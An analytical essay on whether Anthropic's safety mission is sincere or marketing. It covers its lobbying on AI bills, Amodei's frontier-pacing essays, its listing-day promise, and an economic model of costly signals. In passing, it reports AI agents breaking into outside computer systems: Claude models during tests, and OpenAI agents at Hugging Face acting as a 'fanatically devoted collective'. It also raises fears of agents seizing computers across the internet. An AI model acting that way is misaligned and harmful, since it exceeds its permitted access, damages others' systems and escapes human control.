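In 2024 California legislators proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to write safety plans and allowed the state to sue them. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to act before any harm happened and to drop a proposed oversight agency. After legislators weakened it, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. Critics think Anthropic helped gut the best bill available. Its defenders say it came closer to supporting the bill than its main rivals did.

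The next year Amodei argued in *The New York Times* against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. Anthropic also backed SB 53, the milder California law now in force. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had wanted a stronger version, and that supporting any regulation was "politically perilous" at the time. The law's fines are too small to hurt the company, but supporting it made people with influence in Washington hostile to Anthropic.

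That hostility was still strong in August 2026, when David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses. Such critics suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would protect it from smaller competitors. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

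Two months later, a draft federal bill written by Anthropic leaked. It would have overridden significant parts of state AI law and, in Calvin's reading, set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal lobbying, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft only put the company's published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices, and left out some things it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) was unpersuaded, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people who circulate a bill are telling lawmakers what they would accept, and that this one was not clearly better than no bill.

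By the end of November, Amodei had taken a much stronger position. He wrote that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not protect AI companies from lawsuits over harm they carelessly cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points. Accepting full liability could be expensive for a company that expects to sell more AI than anyone else. Criticism of the draft may have changed Amodei's mind, or the draft may never have reflected his views.

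Anthropic has also had to retreat from a letter to Congress about Claude models that broke into outside computer systems during tests. It had blamed badly configured tests and denied that the incidents were evidence of "misaligned goals" in the models, which was the more comfortable explanation for a company about to sell shares. Amodei accepts that the letter and the draft bill could have been handled better, but argues that a company that never made such mistakes would be too cautious about speaking.

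### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei gave two reasons why the whole industry should slow down. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar goals could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

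He defines pacing as taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outside evaluators confirm that it is, not as a halt. He thinks a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster now that researchers have today's models to study.

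| Step | Who has to act | Will Anthropic do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's | Each company | Yes, starting at once |
| Agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress | Companies in democratic countries, with their governments' help | No |
| Coordinate with authoritarian governments | The United States and other democracies | No |

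The first step requires Anthropic to give up some secrecy and may embarrass it. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei didn't give them the power to stop a release, so this step alone doesn't slow anything down. It does make the other two steps more practical, because nobody would trust an agreement to slow down without a way to check it.

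The second step is the expensive one, and Amodei offered to take it only jointly with other developers. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. He also wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Other companies' reactions fit Dario Amodei's theory of a race to the top, at least for measures that require little sacrifice. Within hours, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that President Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy" two days later, and that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the idea by September 17. Grech's subtitle describes the essay as "costing Dario Amodei everything". That was an exaggeration,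 since investors paid a record sum for Anthropic's shares two months later.

In the more detailed November sequel, Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and a paced frontier, along with a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then, and he described its other voluntary actions as first steps toward following the whole framework. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

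Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's essay but considers the plan far too weak. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so he wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard the technical problem is. Anthropic's plan could be enough if a year or two of extra work would solve most of the problem, but if that would take ten years, even a company that carried out every step would be moving too fast.

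### The promise on listing day

On November 19, before ringing the opening bell at Nasdaq, Amodei made a promise that went beyond either essay. He said Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are ...", and would not give in to business or political pressure.

He attached no condition about rivals. Taken literally, the promise restores much of what the 2026 revision of the RSP removed, since Anthropic would have to wait for adequate safety even if its competitors raced ahead. It also covers training, and a lab that delays training loses technical ground as well as sales.

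The company gave investors a different impression in writing. Mowshowitz, who read the October registration statement closely, concluded that pacing is "not something they will do on their own", apart from the evaluators. He also thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. According to NPR, Anthropic warned in the prospectus that there could be "no assurance" that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict.

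The prospectus and the speech differ partly because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. Lawyers therefore fill it with warnings and keep promises to a minimum, while a speech at a celebration encourages more promises and fewer warnings. The two are also compatible, because Amodei didn't say how much confidence is enough or who would judge it, and managers under pressure can become confident sooner. The embedded evaluators may help here if they are free to say publicly that they don't share the company's confidence.

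### Which costs has it been willing to bear?

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The evidence for lost revenue is good. The company turned away Chinese customers, blocked some legitimate biology work, restricted Mythos and lost its Pentagon contract, and in most of these cases it acted without waiting for rivals to do the same. Anthropic has therefore done more than critics acknowledge when they say it will accept only costs that everyone shares.

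The largest item on his list in dollars is the 5% of Anthropic's shares that went to its Public Benefit Fund, worth about $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. All the shareholders paid for that, because each now owns a smaller part of the company. But the gift was an act of generosity rather than caution, since giving away shares doesn't delay a model.

There is much less evidence that Anthropic will give up its lead. It did so in 2022, when it couldn't know what the lead was worth, and perhaps for a time with Mythos, which it could still use in its own research. Since then it has withdrawn its promise to pause alone and signed enormous computing contracts, and it now asks for a slowdown that would also bind its rivals. It has repeatedly accepted limited losses alone, and in February 2026 it risked a large one. It has put off caution that would make it fall behind, which would hurt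 it most, until others agree to share the losses. The listing-day promise commits it to more than that, but Anthropic has not yet publicly held back a model for months while a competitor sold a better one.

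## Is the safety mission marketing?

Anthropic has given up revenue for the sake of caution, but a company can also profit from looking careful. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on the company's reputation. Its signers accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it races to build AI that can improve itself.

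The signers agree on little else. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists safety researchers alongside "accelerationists", who want AI built as fast as possible. Oliver Hart, the economist who described amoral drift with Luigi Zingales, also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". That is a charge of self-deception rather than lying. Other critics think the mission is a sales technique, though they disagree about what it is meant to sell.

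### What is the mission supposed to sell?

The simplest charge is that Anthropic uses its safety mission to sell Claude to cautious businesses. The signers wrote that Anthropic "leverages that reputation to advance its commercial and political ambitions". Insurers and drugmakers have reason to prefer a careful supplier, because a chatbot's mistake can bring them lawsuits and fines. Dubach names Pfizer, Novo Nordisk and the insurer AIG among Anthropic's customers, but he writes that such contracts came down to a "procurement bake-off", a direct comparison of competing products. A reputation for safety may get Claude considered, but Claude still has to beat the other products. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 when customers disliked several of its models, although its mission had not changed.

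The signers also say the mission recruits idealists. Todor Markov made a similar point in April 2025, when he called OpenAI's Charter a "smokescreen". OpenAI's founders did think about recruitment. In a January 2016 email that OpenAI later published, Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that sharing all their science was the right strategy for a while "for recruitment purposes".

Anthropic's mission also attracts staff. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) recalls joining in October 2024 largely because the company seemed sincere. Zarkesh quit about three months before publishing the letter, no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off, but still believes the company selects altruistic employees and leaders. That belief is good evidence against the view that the mission is just marketing, because it comes from a critic who worked there.

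In April 2026, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of using danger to advertise its Mythos model. He called the limits on access to it "clearly incredible marketing" and compared them to announcing a bomb and then selling a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He has a point. A model that can break into computers is probably also very good at writing and repairing software, so even a true warning about it can impress buyers.

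But fear can also hurt business. Fortune reported in August that the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for the public's dislike of AI, which Baker said was making business harder for the whole industry. Other critics complain that Anthropic says too little about the danger. Nate Soares, who signed the statement and posts as So8res, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he believed AI could kill all humans, and that Amodei changed the topic. Saying yes would have served him better if he were using fear to sell software.

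The most political charge is regulatory capture, or shaping rules to protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge that November, after Anthropic described a cyberattack carried out by AI with almost no human oversight. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he thought companies were using questionable studies to win rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download and run. TechCentral.ie reported that he told a Paris audience in 2026, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

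Both men had interests of their own, since Sacks is a venture capitalist and Meta had built its AI strategy around open models. But the economics behind their charge are sound. A rule that costs $20 million a year to comply with would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $100 million a year.

Amodei answers that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most capable models. These limits spare start-ups most of the burden, but they do less for developers of powerful open models, whatever their size. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) summarizes his safety argument that developers can't revoke access to such a model or update its safeguards after releasing it. They could not comply with a law that required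 them to be able to do either, and labs that keep their models closed would then face less competition. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models, so whether the charge holds depends on the text of each proposal.

The Center for AI Safety makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. Both complaints can be true only if Anthropic wants stricter rules for its rivals than for itself. Its support for exempting smaller companies is evidence against that.

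### When does a cautious act reveal a lab's motives?

RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest* (2026) asks whether the company's altruism and its strategic interest fit together too neatly. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepts that a skeptic could find an ulterior motive for each of Anthropic's costly decisions. Economists deal with this problem by looking for costly signals, which are actions that a company with other motives would not find worth taking.

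Suppose a cautious act brings a lab a gain of *b* in reputation, including any extra sales, recruits and political goodwill. The act also brings a purely commercial lab a loss of *c*. A sincere lab's loss is smaller, *s* = *c* − *v*, where *v* is the value it places on the safety itself. Each lab acts when *b* is greater than its own loss.

Say that delaying a product costs $100 million, and that a sincere lab values the added safety at $60 million. Then *c* is 100 and *s* is 40, and the result depends on how much the public admires the delay:

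| Reputation gain (*b*) | Sincere lab | Commercial lab | What outsiders learn from a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Releases | Releases | Neither lab delays |
| $70 million | Delays | Releases | The lab is sincere |
| $150 million | Delays | Delays | Nothing about its motives |

The delay reveals sincerity only when *b* lies between *s* and *c*. If *b* is below *s*, even the sincere lab would lose more than it gained by delaying, so a release doesn't prove that a lab is cynical. If *b* is above *c*, both labs delay, so customers and recruits who reward caution this generously get more of it but can't tell from a delay which lab is sincere.

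Labs care about safety to different degrees, so a costly decision lets outsiders infer a minimum for how much a lab cares, rather than sort labs into sincere and insincere. A lab that expected to give up $100 million for $70 million worth of reputation must have valued something else about the decision at $30 million or more. That something is probably safety, but it could also be pride or a political conviction. Outsiders can also only estimate what the lab expected to lose and gain when it decided.

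### What do the labs' actions reveal?

| Conduct | Cost to a purely commercial lab | Reputation gain | Evidence of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing principles | Very low at first, higher if the lab later breaks them | Moderate | Weak |
| Safety research | Low when it improves the product, higher when it helps rivals or embarrasses the lab | Moderate | Weak to fair |
| Withholding a release | Low if the lab is short of computing power, high if rivals are selling something similar | Often high | Depends on the case |
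| Refusing a contract | High and immediate | Hard to predict | Strong |

Principles bind a company only weakly because it can revise them. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause alone with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself on. Anthropic published the change and its chief science officer explained it to *TIME*, so the signers of the November statement are unfair to say that it weakened its pledges "quietly". But their anger shows that breaking a published promise has consequences.

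Much safety research also pays for itself. Customers get more use from a model that follows its developer's instructions more reliably, so even a lab that didn't care about the public would fund some of this research. A lab gives up more when it publishes a method its rivals can use, or moves scarce researchers away from building the next model. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic recently moved a substantial number of researchers to safety.

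Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is ambiguous evidence. Anthropic was short of computing power, which made *c* small, and if Altman is right about the publicity, *b* was large. A purely commercial lab might have done the same. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is much better evidence, because it risked a large loss without knowing how much admiration it would gain. For example, if it expected to lose $1 billion and gain $600 million, it must have valued its two restrictions on military use at at least $400 million.

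In the model, caution always costs a sincere lab less than a commercial one, but this can be false when caution means falling behind. Suppose the sincere lab in the example believes that its place at the frontier keeps the world safer, and counts the harm a delay would do to safety as an $80 million loss. The delay would then cost it 100 − 60 + 80, or $120 million. That is more than it would cost the commercial lab, so the sincere lab would be less willing to wait.

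Zarkesh found that Anthropic set a disturbingly high bar for any decision that risked falling behind. People who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Zarkesh also suspects that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because the more it trusts them, the harder it is to justify its own speed. These motives would explain why Anthropic has usually been more willing to give up revenue than its lead, even if no one is lying about the mission.

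Zarkesh reports an important exception: Anthropic has delayed its next frontier pretraining run, the long and expensive first stage of building a new model, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Delaying training sets a lab back technically, so it is stronger evidence than a late product launch that the safety mission is more than marketing. The strength of that evidence depends on how long the delay is and whether Anthropic had the computers ready for the run.

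### If caution sells, does the motive matter?

Someone who cares mainly about the public's safety could welcome the charge that the safety mission is marketing. In the last row of the numerical example, the commercial lab also delays its product, and the public is as safe as if the lab had been sincere. A lab can always afford an act for which *b* exceeds *c*, whatever its charter or its founders' beliefs. Critics therefore can't claim that the same precaution is both a profitable sales technique and something a commercial lab can't afford.

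A profitable safety practice can also spread to other labs, which is what Anthropic means by a "race to the top". Suppose letting outside evaluators into a lab costs $10 million a year and attracts recruits and customers worth $30 million, mostly from rivals. The rivals copy the practice to win them back. Once every lab has evaluators, no lab gains an advantage from them, but a lab that dropped the practice would look worse than the others. Each lab still pays its $10 million, and the public gets more oversight of all of them.

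This mechanism is limited because a purely commercial rival copies only what pays. It will copy the evaluators but not a refusal that costs $500 million and brings in $300 million. Commercial competitors are therefore least likely to imitate the acts that best prove a lab's sincerity. The race can spread costlier practices only if the people running other labs share Anthropic's concerns, as Zarkesh thinks many now do.

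### Did rivals copy Anthropic's safety framework?

Anthropic's main example of the race to the top is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which several companies followed with similar frameworks. Dubach's warning that regulatory pressure could explain the resemblance makes the order of events important:

- In September 2023 Anthropic published its policy. The evaluation group now called METR, which had helped with it, urged other labs to adopt policies of the same kind.
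- That autumn the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November.
- OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.
- Days after Google DeepMind's publication, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta and Microsoft published theirs that month.
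- California began requiring frameworks from large developers in January 2026.

Anthropic's example probably influenced the early frameworks, since OpenAI's appeared three months later and had a similar design. But METR was also promoting the idea, and a government was already asking companies for such frameworks. Meta and Microsoft published theirs when a deadline arrived, which fits outside pressure better than competition for recruits. The companies also shared an interest in showing that they could regulate themselves.

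These explanations are compatible. A government can more easily ask every company for a framework after one company has written one. In that case, Anthropic did raise its rivals' standards, but through officials rather than the market.

The safety commitments that no government required are a fairer test of the market's power. The most expensive of these, and the one that would have mattered most, was Anthropic's promise to pause even if its competitors didn't. If the race to the top had worked for that promise, other companies would have matched it. Instead, Anthropic withdrew it on the grounds that its competitors weren't holding back.

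Dubach suggests comparing how fast rivals adopt safety practices with how fast they match new capabilities. In May 2026, he judged that capabilities were spreading faster. Later events are more encouraging. Within hours of Amodei's September essay, OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, which no law yet required. However, the break-in at Hugging Face had just given every lab a reason to reassure the public.

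OpenAI has since gone first itself, by publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and help to show how quickly a lab is improving. Zarkesh says that this is among the secrets labs guard most closely, and that OpenAI disclosed it without any assurance that competitors would follow. The figures could help the labs agree on a speed limit, though Zarkesh adds that OpenAI may expect a limit based on them to suit its own position. Even so, the disclosure gave rivals useful information, and it shows that a company other than Anthropic can start a race to the top.

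### Which safety will nobody buy?

Customers pay for safety that they notice and that protects them. A bank can tell if its chatbot invents an account balance, but it is much less likely to notice, or pay for, a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to attack a hospital.

Some customers pay to have safeguards loosened. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic advertised new models before its listing with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and about 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. At the time, OpenAI was warning its customers that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic's change may have done no harm, because a more accurate filter can let more scientists through without helping a terrorist. But while customers notice when a filter blocks them by mistake,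 they have no way of knowing what else it lets through.

Data retention is a less comfortable example, because protecting customers conflicted with protecting everyone else. Many businesses want a supplier to keep no record of what they type, but without records a lab has a harder time finding people who misuse its models. Anthropic decided to stop offering the no-records option, then reversed the decision. Zarkesh lists this among the safety policies that gave way to competition. Mowshowitz mentions the data-retention rules on Anthropic's Fable model when discussing the company's weak third quarter.

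The market does even worse with rare catastrophes. Suppose a safeguard costs a lab $50 million a year in lost sales and halves the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, from 0.2% to 0.1%. On average, it prevents $100 million of harm a year, which makes it worthwhile for society. But if the lab would bear only $5 billion of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, the safeguard saves it an average of $5 million a year. A purely commercial lab would install the safeguard only if the gain in reputation were worth more than $45 million a year.

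A safeguard against a rare disaster probably wouldn't work as marketing, because the public can't see it working. Suppose it raises a lab's chance of getting through ten years without the disaster from 98% to 99%. Customers who compared that lab's record with the record of a lab without the safeguard would almost always see no difference.

Making labs pay for all the harm they cause would change the result, because the safeguard would then save its owner $100 million a year. But liability works only for disasters that a lab can afford to pay for and a court can trace to the lab, which excludes any disaster that leaves nobody to sue.

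Competition could also erode the safeguards that labs already have. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay that Anthropic and OpenAI had become much more careful about which questions their models answer. She wondered if they would reconsider that caution when customers could turn to open Chinese models that would probably answer anything.

### What the prospectus leaves out

Anthropic told investors on the cover of its registration statement that its legal form is "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". It devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX used 38 pages for its own listing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. The section includes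 the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that all these harms appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. For example, the company warns that its models might develop faster than its safety measures, and that the resulting incidents "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, compares the section with a register of 103 AI risks he compiled in a project with Oxfam. Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills that can follow, as happened to a Polish doctor in his register.

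Part of the criticism applies to any company's prospectus, since the warnings in these documents are meant to inform investors and protect the company from their lawsuits. Some of Chakravorti's other examples, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm, have nothing to do with Anthropic.

For the same reason, the section's length doesn't prove sincerity. Any well-advised company will be candid when silence would hurt it more. The section doesn't read like fear-based advertising either. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

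Chakravorti's stronger argument rests on Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, which requires it to report on how it has served the people it affects. He says its disclosures so far describe efforts rather than results. He proposes a "Public Risk Statement" that would cover harms to people who aren't shareholders and explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

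Publishing a list of the people its products had harmed would be evidence that Anthropic's safety mission is more than marketing, because a company interested only in its reputation would be unlikely to do so unless the law required it. Anthropic already warns investors that its comments about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation", and such a list would be far more useful to a plaintiff.
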